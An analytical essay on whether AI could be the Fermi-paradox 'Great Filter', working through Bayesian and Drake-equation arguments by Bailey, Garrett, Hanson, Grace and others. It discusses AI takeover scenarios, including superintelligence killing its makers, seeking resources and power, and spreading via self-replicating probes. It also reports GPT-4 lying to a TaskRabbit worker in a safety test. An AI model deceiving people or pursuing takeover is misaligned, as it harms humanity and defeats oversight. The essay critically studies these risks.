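# Using methods from astrobiology to judge the risk of an AI catastrophe

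## Why a catastrophe without precedent invites methods from astrobiology

Astrobiology is the study of how life begins and how widely it occurs in the universe. Astrobiologists know of only one inhabited planet, so they have had to find ways to reason about probability without a long record of cases. Some writers have applied these methods to the possibility that an AI system will one day destroy human civilisation. Bailey (2023) made the plainest such proposal in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, urging the US intelligence community to draw on astrobiology when it ranks anthropogenic risks (those that come from human activity rather than from nature).

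People usually estimate a risk by counting past cases. An insurer, for example, works out a driver's chance of an accident from how often similar drivers have had one. The cases counted are called the reference class. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by two critics of AI forecasting, argues that human extinction through AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligence (an AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks) or lose control of one. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid ending a civilisation, though nobody has seen that happen, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use the physical relation between an impact's size and its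 frequency to extrapolate to large ones. AI forecasters have nothing similar, so they rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%.

Smaller harms from AI leave a record. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reported on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. This record is still young, and *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers lack the figures they need on the frequency and size of losses. A fuller record would help insurers, but nobody could use it to estimate the frequency of a civilisation-ending disaster without also knowing how the rate of AI disasters falls as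 their size grows. That relation is known for asteroids but not for AI.

### What one inhabited planet can show

The standard way to weigh thin evidence is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use in the form of odds. For two hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, how much more probable A was than B before the evidence. The second is the probability of seeing E if A is true divided by the probability of seeing E if B is true. Their product is the posterior odds. Suppose a coin is either fair or has two heads, with even odds, and it lands heads three times. This result is certain if the coin has two heads and has a probability of 1/8 if the coin is fair, so the odds become 8 to 1 in favour of two heads. If the evidence had been equally probable under both hypotheses, the odds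 would not have changed.

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the existence of life on Earth doesn't help us decide whether life begins easily on Earth-like planets or hardly ever does. Anyone who considers the question must already be living on a planet where life began. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (Baak and Snoek, 2026) sets out the argument in terms of probabilities. The likelihood of observing that life began on our own planet is 1 under both hypotheses, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Brewer (2008) wrote in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* that if only one planet had intelligent life, we would find ourselves on it.

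Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, illustrate the point with an urn of red and white balls in unknown proportion. If someone draws one ball and it is white, white balls are probably common. Now suppose you sleep while someone draws ball after ball and wakes you only when a white one appears. As long as the urn holds at least one white ball, you will see one whatever the proportion, so you learn almost nothing from seeing it.

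Our existence tells us a little about how likely a suitable planet is to produce observers, because we would not be here if none could. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) work out how much in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. If there are N suitable planets and each has a chance p of producing observers, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is close to 1 when p is well above 1/N and close to 0 when p is well below it. Our existence is therefore evidence against values of p much smaller than 1/N, but it hardly distinguishes among the rest. With ten billion planets, for example, it barely helps us tell whether p is one in a billion or one in two.

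Across that range, the result depends mostly on the prior. Balbi and Lingam calculated the lowest chance of life per habitable planet that is still credible at 95% confidence, assuming 10,000 habitable planets in the Galaxy. With a prior that favours common life, they got about 5%, the same as before they took account of life on Earth. A prior that spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude gave about 5 in 100,000, and a pessimistic one gave less than 1 in 100 trillion. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) found that the prior also dominates when the evidence is how early life appeared on Earth. A second, independent origin of life would be far stronger evidence than that early appearance.

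In *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, Whitmire (2025) disputes Carter's starting point on the grounds that any evidence has probability 1 once we have it. After a coin has landed heads three times, for example, we still treat that result as more probable for a two-headed coin than for a fair one. Whitmire argues that we should likewise use the probability, before life began on Earth, that it would begin. That probability is near 1 if life starts easily and below 1/10 if it does not. If we initially consider the two possibilities equally likely, the probability that life starts easily rises above about 0.91.

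The coin is a poor match for the Earth because someone watching the coin would have been there to record tails, but nobody is present on the planets where life failed to start. Whitmire's figure depends on treating Earth as a planet picked in advance, and the sleeper at the urn did not pick the ball in advance. Baak and Snoek side with Whitmire, yet their limit for the whole observable universe is modest. They conclude that the expected number of communicating civilisations is at least 0.051, since any smaller number would leave less than a 5% chance that even one existed. Brewer and colleagues' limit has the same form, and both limits exclude only a universe that would probably have been empty.

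The Copernican principle, the idea that our position is not special, is another way to learn more from a single planet. In cosmology it means precisely that the universe looks on average the same from every place and in every direction. Writers on life elsewhere often stretch it further. *Solar Hegemony* (2025) takes it to mean that our experience should be representative of all observers, and Bailey uses it to argue that Earth should be an average Earth-like planet, so life should not be rare. Balbi and Lingam point out that the answer depends on the reference class. Earth is unusual among planets in general, and even its star is a less common type than the small red stars that make up most of the Galaxy's stars. Among planets similar to Earth, it is typical by definition. It may be the only planet with an intelligent species, and if so, we can't learn how common such planets are from the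 fact that it is typical of them.

The likelihoods behave similarly for AI. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a forum post, uses the odds form above to argue that a theory on which AI eventually kills everyone and a theory on which it never does may both predict another ordinary year, so living through one barely changes the odds. However, astrobiologists have one success and cannot see the failures, while AI risk researchers have no catastrophe and a short run of years without one. Šekrst (2026) draws a broader parallel in *Astrobiology and the Transformation of Scientific Epistemology*, arguing that researchers in both fields often find several incompatible theories that fit the same observations.

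### The silence and the Drake equation

Astrobiologists have a second observation, which is that astronomers have detected no civilisation beyond Earth. The Milky Way has something like 10¹¹ planets, and the observable universe has about 2 × 10²² stars. By colleagues' later accounts, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. The Fermi paradox is the tension between so many possible homes for intelligent life and the absence of any sign of it. Below, "the silence" refers to that absence.

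The Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised in the 1960s, organises the first half of the paradox. It multiplies seven factors to get N, the number of civilisations in the Galaxy whose signals we could detect:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

| Factor | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| R\* | Stars that form in the Galaxy each year | 10 |
| f_p | Fraction of those stars with planets | 0.5 |
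| n_e | Average number of planets suitable for life around each such star | 0.2 |
| f_l | Fraction of suitable planets on which life begins | 0.1 |
| f_i | Fraction of planets with life on which intelligence appears | 0.01 |
| f_c | Fraction of civilisations that send detectable signals into space | 0.1 |
| L | Years for which they keep sending them | 10,000 |

The values only illustrate the arithmetic, and their product is one civilisation. Each fraction applies to the cases that remain after the previous factor. Brewer and colleagues compare this to finding the share of the world's people born in Sydney by multiplying the share born in Australia by the share of Australians born in Sydney. Astronomers can estimate the first three factors from observation. Baak and Snoek note that the plausible ranges for the others can span tens of orders of magnitude.

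L is the term most relevant to catastrophe, because a civilisation that destroys itself stops sending signals. With the other values unchanged, an L of 100 million years gives 10,000 civilisations in the Galaxy now, and an L of one century gives 0.01, most probably none. A silent sky could therefore mean that civilisations are short-lived, but it could equally mean that f_l or f_i is tiny. The product alone does not show which explanation is right.

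### The Great Filter as a budget

The economist Robin Hanson used this ambiguity to make an argument about the human future. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) begins with the claim that a civilisation able to travel between the stars would spread. Life on Earth has moved into every niche it could reach, and a few willing colonists would be enough even if nearly everyone else stayed at home. Within a million years or so, the colonists would be taking asteroids apart to build solar collectors and changing the light of stars. Astronomers see no sign of this, and physical processes that don't involve life explain stars and galaxies very well.

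Hanson lists nine steps from dead matter to such an expansion: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and colonisation. At least one must be very improbable. Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes the whole path so improbable. An early filter lies before humanity's present stage, and a late filter lies after it.

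Some astronomers reply that there is nothing to explain yet, because the search for other civilisations has barely begun. *The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) reports this objection and answers that an expansion on Hanson's scale would have been obvious by now. This counters the claim that we have not listened long enough for radio signals, but it does not help if large-scale colonisation is impossible or if civilisations that could expand seldom want to.

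The argument is clearest as a budget. Suppose there are 10¹⁰ suitable planets. Call the chance that one of them gets as far as humanity has p_past, and the chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to expand visibly p_future. The expected number of visible civilisations is then

10¹⁰ × p_past × p_future

If that number is 1, the chance of seeing none is about 37%. At 3 it is 5%, and at 10 it is less than 1 in 20,000. So the silence implies that p_past × p_future is about 10⁻¹⁰ or less. If p_past is 10⁻¹⁰, p_future may be close to 1. If p_past is 10⁻², p_future is at most 10⁻⁸, and almost no civilisation like ours ever spreads. These numbers are illustrative. A different count of planets would change the limit on the product, but a higher p_past would still mean a lower limit on p_future. Hanson's own example covers all the stars in the observable universe and has eleven hurdles, each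 with about a 1% chance of being passed, which gives a total of 10⁻²². Only the last hurdle, that humanity avoids destroying itself or permanently banning colonisation, lies ahead.

Because of this trade-off, Hanson regards the discovery of life elsewhere as bad news. Independent life on Mars would suggest that the first steps are easy, and the easier the past steps were, the more of the filter must lie ahead. Wilman and colleagues describe what a survey of other planets might find if the filter is late or early. If it is late, biosignatures (observable signs of life) should be common, but technosignatures (observable signs of technology) should be scarce or absent if the filter comes soon after our stage. If it is early, life would be rarer, but life that got past the filter would face little to stop it from becoming visible.

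How far the silence should move anyone depends on what they believed about the past steps to begin with. Suppose p_past is either 10⁻² (easy) or 10⁻¹⁰ (hard), and p_future is either one in ten (easy) or 10⁻⁹ (hard), with even odds on the future and no connection between the two. An easy past with an easy future would mean ten million visible civilisations, and the silence eliminates it. Each of the other three combinations gives an empty sky at least 90% of the time. Bayes' theorem then yields:

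| Prior chance that the past steps were hard | Chance of an easy future before the silence | Chance of an easy future after it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 32% |
| 10% | 50% | 9% |

Someone who already thinks that intelligent life is a fluke learns almost nothing about the future from the silence, and someone who thinks it is easy should be alarmed. Our own existence does little to decide between them, since it rules out only values of p_past well below 10⁻¹⁰. (The table gives no extra weight to hypotheses with more observers in them, which some philosophers think it should.)

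A low p_future is compatible with a low chance of extinction. Hanson allows that travel between the stars may be much harder than it looks, in which case humanity could have a good chance of surviving but little chance of leaving the solar system. The budget also does not identify what makes p_future low. Hanson's main examples of late dangers were nuclear war and ecological collapse, and substituting AI for them requires a further argument.

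Writers on AI risk have borrowed four tools from astrobiology. The best known is the Great Filter. The others are the correction for observation selection effects (distortions that arise because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them), methods for inference from a single case, and the practice of breaking an unknown into a Drake-style product of conditional steps. The question is whether each tool changes what we should believe about AI.

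## The case that AI is the Great Filter

Hanson's budget limits how often civilisations like ours can spread visibly, but it does not identify what stops them. Bailey and Garrett both argue that AI does. Bailey argues this by ruling out other candidates. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, compares how fast AI and space travel develop and concludes that technical civilisations last only a century or two.

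### Ruling out the other candidates

Bailey divides the possible causes into natural and anthropogenic. Asteroid impacts, extreme volcanic eruptions and gamma-ray bursts (intense flashes of radiation from distant stellar explosions) could all sterilise a planet. Bailey discounts them, partly because a 2019 study put the chance of human extinction from all natural causes below 1 in 14,000 a year. The origin of life is another natural candidate, since it might almost never happen. Bailey expects it to happen readily where conditions allow, arguing that the physics of complex systems favours it, that organisms on Earth live in places biologists once thought uninhabitable, and that Earth should be typical (the Copernican argument).

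Of the human-made causes, Bailey considers climate change too slow to be the filter, which would have to strike before an intelligent species could respond. People have had ample warning about the climate, whether or not they act on it. Nuclear war would be fast enough, but humanity has survived two world wars and the Cold War, nuclear powers fear retaliation, and few groups have the expertise and materials to build the weapons. Bailey argues that if the filter lies ahead of us and is of our own making, it is more likely to be a technology that is hard to control and whose dangers people underrate, a description that fits AI better than nuclear weapons.

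Bailey also gives direct reasons to fear AI. Engineers cannot fully explain what deep learning systems produce. One image generator produced a zombie-like woman with burnt-out eye sockets from prompts with no evident connection to the image. Bailey expects similar surprises from systems that pursue goals. The goals a system comes to act on may differ from the objectives its designers gave it. In safety tests in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, after telling the worker that it had a vision impairment.

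Bailey's case against AI centres on the second species argument, which comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. A sufficiently advanced AI would in effect be another intelligent species on our planet. Modern humans last lived alongside such a species when the Neanderthals were alive, and our ancestors interbred with them, killed them and possibly ate them. Bailey uses two theses from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to answer the objection that a machine would have no urge to conquer because it would lack our evolved instincts. According to the orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very capable AI need not share our values. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources, power and their own survival. Humans and machines would then compete for the same things. An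 AI that could rewrite its own code might also improve quickly into a superintelligence, and humans would then lose that competition.

Hanson disputed the comparison with a rival species in June 2023, at a symposium on AI safety that Bailey organised for 65 academics and intelligence officials. National Intelligence University's *Academia and Intelligence Community Discuss AI Safety* (2023) reports his argument that AI systems are made by humans and descend from them, so humans should not treat them as a hostile faction. Others at the symposium disagreed. The dispute matters for the filter because Hanson's original argument concerns whatever stops a planet from producing life that expands visibly through space. If machines replaced us and then spread through space, our planet would have passed the filter despite the catastrophe for humanity.

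Bailey acknowledges that there is no astrobiological evidence that AI is the filter. Finding an alien AI with no trace of the biological species that built it would be such evidence. Bailey also suggests that the filter could be an AI from another planet that wipes out any civilisation it detects.

### The advice to intelligence agencies

Bailey recommends that governments consider a global moratorium on some kinds of AI research, with the United States in the lead. Intelligence agencies would work with allied countries to analyse AI risks from the perspective of the Great Filter. Bailey sees this as urgent partly because, in April 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that an AI with general human-level abilities would arrive in 2032.

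The cosmic perspective is meant to correct two errors. First, people who would be devastated by a relative's terminal illness often react little to the prospect of human extinction, although it would kill the same relative. Bailey attributes this to a habit of judging the description of an event instead of the event itself. The second error is anthropic bias, Bailey's term for an observation selection effect. A species that estimates its danger from its own history will find no catastrophe that killed everyone, and so may think itself safer than it is. Bailey argues that taking a cosmic perspective instead of our usual human-centred one reduces this bias.

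The Great Filter argument only partly avoids the observer selection effect. The absence of signs of alien civilizations is evidence about other planets, so it avoids the problem that we could never find our own extinction in our own past. But this absence indicates danger ahead only if the steps behind us were fairly easy. Our main evidence about those steps is our own existence, so the selection effect still applies when we estimate p_past.

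### Early and late filters are not equivalent

Bailey gives two versions of the Great Filter and calls them "logically equivalent". In one, some event that intelligent life requires is extremely unlikely. In the other, some catastrophe is likely to stop life from spreading through the cosmos. This is right in one sense, since a step that one planet in a hundred passes is also a step that ninety-nine fail. Both versions also explain why we see no signs of other civilizations, but they have different implications for our future.

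In the budget above, the sky could be empty because p_past is tiny, even with p_future close to 1, or because p_future is close to 0, even with a larger p_past. In the first case, an intelligence agency would have no reason to worry about a late filter. Bailey relies on this difference in observing that the more easily life evolves, the bleaker our future looks.

Bailey prefers the catastrophe version because the other version places Earth in the tail of the distribution of Earth-like planets, when we should expect it to be average. But if only unusual planets produce observers, every observer will live on an unusual planet, as Balbi and Lingam illustrated with their urn. Bailey also misstates the preferred version as an event that "usually prevents the emergence of intelligent life". Such an event would come before any species able to build AI, so AI could not cause it.

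### What the elimination leaves out

An argument by elimination works only if the list of candidates is close to complete. Suppose there are five candidates (natural disasters, the origin of life, climate change, nuclear war and AI), each with a prior probability of 20%. If good arguments make each of the first four ten times less likely, AI's share rises to 20/28, or about 71%. If each candidate instead starts at 10%, leaving 50% for unlisted causes, the same arguments raise AI's share only to 10/64, or about 16%, while the share for unlisted causes rises to 78%. These priors are invented, but they show how much Bailey's conclusion depends on the probability given to unlisted causes.

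Bailey skips most of the biological steps on Hanson's list, moving from the origin of life straight to the dangers of an industrial society. One skipped step is the evolution of the complex cell, the kind that makes up all plants, animals and fungi. Wilman and colleagues report that scientists propose this as an early filter more often than any other step towards intelligent life, although others dispute that it was so improbable. Wilman and colleagues also describe the Gaian bottleneck, a hypothesis that life could start easily but almost never last, because young planets soon become uninhabitable unless life appears quickly and begins to regulate the climate.

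Other candidates lie ahead of us. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes depopulation. A species intelligent enough to develop medicine will probably develop contraception too, and its numbers may then decline until it dies out. Wilman and colleagues mention pandemics and the possibility that civilisations grow too fast across the Galaxy and collapse. Bailey refers readers to a longer list of possible filters but does not go through it when eliminating candidates.

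The reasons for ruling out the listed candidates are also weaker than they look. Bailey argues that survivors underestimate how often natural disasters sterilise planets, and treats this as a further reason to discount such disasters. But disasters that happen more often than we thought are a better candidate for the filter. The 2019 limit is on human extinction, but a filter could have killed microbes on other planets billions of years ago. Bailey notes that the limit assumes a constant rate of disasters and that the early solar system was more violent.

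A filter can also be slow, as long as civilisations fail to stop it. Bertolami (2025), in *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology*, emphasises the damage that industrial societies do to their planets, and lists AI among the dangers as a cause of mass unemployment. Bertolami cites an argument that any technological society will inevitably undermine its own habitat, but does not regard this outcome as certain. Wilman and colleagues give an example of how slow growth could become dangerous. If humanity's energy use kept rising at 2.6% a year, the waste heat alone would begin to warm the Earth by about 2250.

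Humanity's survival of the nuclear age is weak evidence too. If the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war were 1% a year, we would have had about a 45% chance of surviving the past eighty years, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand years. Our survival so far is therefore compatible with a nuclear danger severe enough to end nearly every civilisation that faces it for long.

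### Garrett's race between AI and space travel

Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, makes a case that does not depend on ruling out other candidates for the filter. It assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way and develop AI early in their history. AI improves quickly because it depends largely on data and computation. Settling other planets is slow because it requires large amounts of energy, better materials and ways to keep bodies healthy in a harsh environment. Garrett suggests that superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, but that a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or even centuries. Nearly every civilisation would then face superintelligence while still living on one planet.

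A civilisation spread across several worlds could survive a disaster that would destroy one confined to a single planet. Survivors on the other worlds could learn from the disaster, and isolated outposts could serve as places to test dangerous systems. Garrett describes how, even before superintelligence arises, rival states could hand military decisions to AI systems and a conflict could escalate into nuclear war faster than anyone intended. A superintelligence might later decide that biological beings use too much energy and space, and could kill them with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with machines would save us, since a superintelligence would gain little from a biological body that is slow and takes a lot of resources to maintain.

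Parts of this argument are weak. Garrett expects AI to be an important tool for settling other planets, so faster progress in AI would also speed up settlement. Distance also protects a colony only from an AI that cannot follow. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) points out that superintelligent machines could reach a colony before its human settlers did, since they would tolerate much greater acceleration. Settlement would therefore help much less against a hostile superintelligence than against a nuclear war on Earth.

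Garrett uses this timing to derive L, the number of years for which a civilisation sends detectable signals. L is about 100 to 200 years if the disaster comes before the civilisation settles other planets. In *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, an article for the general public in The Conversation, Garrett gives a figure of less than 100 years. This is the time between about 1960, when humanity became able to exchange signals between the stars, and about 2040, when superintelligence may emerge. Garrett therefore bases the typical lifetime of civilisations throughout the Galaxy on the history of one civilisation and a forecast about its future.

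### Working through the sum

Garrett then puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. The three astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1 a year. Garrett takes the product of the next three, for life, intelligence and technology, to be 0.1 as well, which gives:

N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

With L between 100 and 200 years, N is between 1 and 2, so only one or two civilisations, including ours, would be sending radio signals in the Galaxy at any one time. Garrett observes that this is consistent with the failure of every search so far.

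The silence is consistent with a short lifetime, but the calculation assumes that lifetime. It shows that if AI ends civilisations within 200 years, we should expect to hear very little. The silence supports the claim about AI only if it would be less likely with longer-lived civilisations, which depends on the second 0.1. Garrett calls that value optimistic and notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. The table shows the lifetime at which N equals 1 for different values of the product.

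| Product of the factors for life, intelligence and technology | N | Lifetime that gives one civilisation at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Garrett's value) | 0.01 L | 100 years |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ L | 10,000 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ L | 10 million years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ L | 10 billion years |

In the last row, the Galaxy would usually be empty apart from us even if civilisations lasted for billions of years. The silence is therefore evidence against long lifetimes only for someone who believes that intelligent life arises easily. Even with Garrett's optimistic factors, the silence is compatible with lifetimes much longer than 200 years. A lifetime of 100,000 years would give N = 1,000. If those civilisations were spread evenly over a disc 100,000 light years across, the nearest would typically be about 1,400 light years away. Radio searches could easily have missed all of them. Garrett says that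 radio leakage like Earth's would be extremely hard to detect even from nearby stars, and that current instruments see too little of the sky to have much chance of finding a handful of civilisations.

Garrett's stronger evidence is that astronomers have found no civilisations that use the energy of whole stars or galaxies, whose effects would be visible from much further away. But this absence is harder to explain by AI because, as Garrett concedes, machines would be especially well suited to space travel. Centauri Dreams, in its commentary on the paper, objects that the estimated lifespan of 100 to 200 years may apply to biological civilisations, while the machines that replaced them should still be visible. The earth scientist Craig Walton argues in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* that AI can explain the silence only if it destroys itself along with its makers. Garrett does describe a war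 that destroys the AI systems as well, in his article for The Conversation. *The Dark Planet*, a forum post defending the AI filter, suggests instead that a surviving AI might build nothing an astronomer would notice.

### How deadly AI would have to be

L is an average, so a few very long-lived civilisations can raise it enormously. Suppose AI destroys 99 civilisations in every 100 after 150 years, and the remaining one lasts 100 million years. The average lifetime is about a million years, and Garrett's equation gives 10,000 civilisations existing at once. To keep the average down to 200 years, no more than about one civilisation in two million could survive for 100 million years.

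Garrett comes close to claiming that AI is the Great Filter. The paper states that almost all technical civilisations collapse on a timescale set by their adoption of AI, and that it is "probable" that all of them will misjudge its effects. Centauri Dreams questions the word "probable" because it reflects our own outlook, and we know nothing about how other species make decisions. Some might develop AI slowly or settle other planets first, and a few might be lucky. The more civilisations vary, the harder it is to believe that a single technology destroys nearly all of them.

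Bailey's argument must meet the same requirement. Showing that AI is dangerous is much easier than showing that it is the Great Filter. If AI destroyed half of all civilisations, it would only halve the number we should expect to see, which would explain almost none of the silence. But a one in two chance of destruction would be an appalling risk for us, so AI would not be safe just because it failed to explain the silence.

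A filter this severe would also count against the policies that both writers recommend. Garrett calls for strict global regulation of AI and more effort to settle other planets, but expects regulation to be very difficult, if not impossible. If millions of civilisations reached our stage and AI destroyed nearly all of them, many presumably saw the danger and tried to regulate it. Their failure would suggest that regulation seldom works. The case for a moratorium is easier to make from direct evidence about AI systems, such as their deceptive behaviour in tests, than from the fate of hypothetical civilisations.

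### The same sum with a different explanation

Wilman and colleagues briefly consider Garrett's argument in their account of a symposium discussion on the Great Filter. They agree that superintelligence could threaten humanity within a few centuries, but they find the implications for the filter "less clear-cut". Other dangers that a civilisation creates for itself, alone or in combination, could have much the same result. The equation includes a civilisation's lifetime but not what ends it, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic after 150 years would give the same N as a hostile AI.

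*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) keeps the idea of a late filter but moves it to before a civilisation can use AI to run and extend its industry in space with little help from living beings. On this account, AI might destroy a civilisation first, as Garrett fears, but the barrier could also be political instability or the difficulty of building industry away from the home planet. Ivliev, an independent researcher, doubts that every civilisation past that point would refrain from sending out small probes, since doing so would take few of its resources.

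Garrett has since offered a different explanation of the silence. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, replaces L with τ_d, the time for which we could detect a civilisation with our present instruments. Suppose that a civilisation's level of technology grows exponentially at a rate α. We begin to detect it when its technology reaches a level K_min, and we lose it when its technology passes K_max and becomes something our instruments cannot recognise. The time between the two is:

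τ_d = (1/α) × ln(K_max / K_min)

Garrett assumes technology improves a millionfold between these levels, which makes the logarithm about 14. If technology doubles every 100 years, α is about 0.007 a year and the window lasts about 2,000 years. If it doubles every five years, as Garrett thinks reasonable for an era of rapid AI progress, α is about 0.14 a year and the window lasts about 100 years. The size of the improvement matters much less than the rate, because the window grows only with its logarithm.

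Garrett puts this window into the same equation, with the same optimistic factors, and a window of 100 to 200 years again gives one or two detectable civilisations. In this version, AI makes civilisations advance so fast that we can no longer recognise their signals, though they may be numerous and live for a very long time. Garrett calls this a "transcendence filter" and contrasts it with both rarity and self-destruction. The same figure of one or two civilisations accompanied both the 2024 warning that AI would destroy us within two centuries and the 2025 suggestion that civilisations with AI might flourish for aeons, so the calculation cannot favour either account.

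The transcendence filter also has weaknesses. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, restates the model and lists several things that could keep a civilisation visible for longer, including automatic beacons and enormous structures around stars, which might outlast their builders. Some civilisations might also choose to stop advancing. Garrett recommends that astronomers search for waste heat from such structures. Anything that uses a lot of energy must give off heat, whatever technology it runs on, so a civilisation that had outgrown radio could still be visible. The filter therefore explains missing radio signals better than it explains the absence of large-scale engineering, which was the stronger part of Garrett's evidence in 2024.

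## The case that the silence tells against an AI takeover

An AI able to destroy its makers could probably also build spacecraft, and spreading machines would be as visible as spreading organisms. A takeover would then replace one visible civilisation with another, which would not explain the silence. If such takeovers were common, astronomers should have seen the results, so the silence is evidence that they are not common.

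Katja Grace made this argument in 2010 in a forum post, *SIA says AI is no big threat*. If our AI goes on to reshape the reachable universe, Grace reasoned, our star will have passed the whole of the filter. We would also be the first in our part of the universe to get this far, since any predecessor would already have remade it. Nearly all of the filter would then have to lie behind us. Anyone who thinks that some of it may lie ahead should therefore consider such an AI less likely on learning how large the filter is. Grace concluded that the silence makes it less likely that humans will colonise space peacefully, and also less likely that a hostile AI will colonise it after killing us. (Grace thought the effect much stronger for those who accept the self-indication assumption, the rule that one's own existence favours hypotheses with more observers.)

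Hanson credited Grace with this insight in *Beware Future Filters* (2010) and used it to shorten the list of late dangers. Astronomers can see more than 10²⁰ old stars, and none has produced a visible interstellar civilisation, so the filter must span at least 20 powers of ten. If a tenth of those powers are still ahead of us, our chance of expanding is at most 10⁻², or 1%. Hanson removed from the list any danger that would be visible from far away, such as a powerful hostile AI or a fast-spreading swarm of self-copying nanomachines. The remaining dangers included engineered pandemics, nuclear war, sudden extreme climate change, a totalitarian government that ends growth, and hostile aliens. They all seemed improbable to him, and he guessed that almost the whole filter was behind us, perhaps at the origin of life. He still recommended building refuges, because they would protect people against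 most of the remaining dangers.

Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, presented the argument as a conflict between believing that the filter is late and believing that our main danger is an unfriendly AI that expands. An unfriendly AI is one whose goals are incompatible with human flourishing. If the filter is late, many civilisations must have reached our stage without producing an unfriendly AI that expands, so the more confident you are in a late filter, the less you should fear such an AI. Greater confidence that it is our main danger should make you think that civilisations like ours are extremely rare. Lewis acknowledged that someone could still fear AI for other reasons. For example, a planet might have a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, which might then have a one in ten chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence.

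The philosopher Stuart Armstrong made this argument in 2014, in *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*. He argued that an AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must come before AI. If AI is easy to build, humanity is close to building it or could have done so already, and the filter must be behind us. Otherwise, AI must be so hard to build that almost no civilisation ever does it, since a delay of a few centuries makes no difference over billions of years. Progress in AI since 2014 has made that alternative less plausible. One reader suggested that civilisations might instead tend to die just before they build AI. Another replied that different civilisations would develop technologies in different orders, so it would be surprising if the same danger destroyed nearly all of them at that point.

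The objection applies to Bailey's and Garrett's use of the filter more than to the general case for worrying about AI. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* is an earlier forum version of Lewis's post. A commenter there wrote that people at the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, had never used hostile AI to explain the silence and thought it made the silence harder to explain.

### How machines could spread

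The usual proposal for expanding with few resources is the self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that travels to another star, builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. If the number of probes doubles with each generation, 37 generations would produce one for every star in the Galaxy. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that humanity may have the technology for self-replication before it has engines for interstellar flight. Ellery also notes that a self-replicating probe needs a capable AI to run it. A civilisation that has built a superintelligence therefore already has one of the most difficult components.

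Garrett concedes that machines would be well suited to space travel, and suggests that humans might send very light electronic probes, perhaps with AI components, towards the nearest star before the end of this century. This fits badly with the claim that AI explains the silence. Bailey's argument has a similar difficulty. Bailey expects AI to compete with us because agents with almost any goal will seek resources. But most resources are not on Earth, so an AI with that motive would have a reason to leave.

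Some of Armstrong's readers doubted that any self-replicating machine could survive the journey between stars. Colonisation may also be patchy, an idea Ivliev attributes to Geoffrey Landis. If each colony can reach only nearby stars and many colonies never send out others, large regions may stay empty. These difficulties would limit biological settlers as well as machines, so they would explain the silence whether or not AI destroys anyone.

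### Four possible outcomes

A small calculation shows what we could infer about AI from the silence if expansion is feasible. Suppose many civilisations have reached our stage and all tend to meet the same fate, which is one of four outcomes. The priors below are invented. If the usual outcome is expansion, the chance of seeing an empty sky is 1%, as it would be if the expected number of visible civilisations were between four and five. If the usual outcome leaves nothing to see, the chance is 100%.

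| Usual outcome | Prior | Likelihood of the silence | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces its makers and expands | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 1% |
| The disaster destroys both AI and makers | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 48% |
| AI replaces its makers but stays quiet | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 48% |
| The makers survive and expand | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2% |

Each posterior is the product in its row divided by the sum of the four products, 0.208. In this example, the silence lowers the probability of a takeover followed by expansion from 30% to about 1%, which fits Grace and Lewis's argument. But it raises the total probability of an AI catastrophe, in which the makers are destroyed or replaced, from 50% to 98%.

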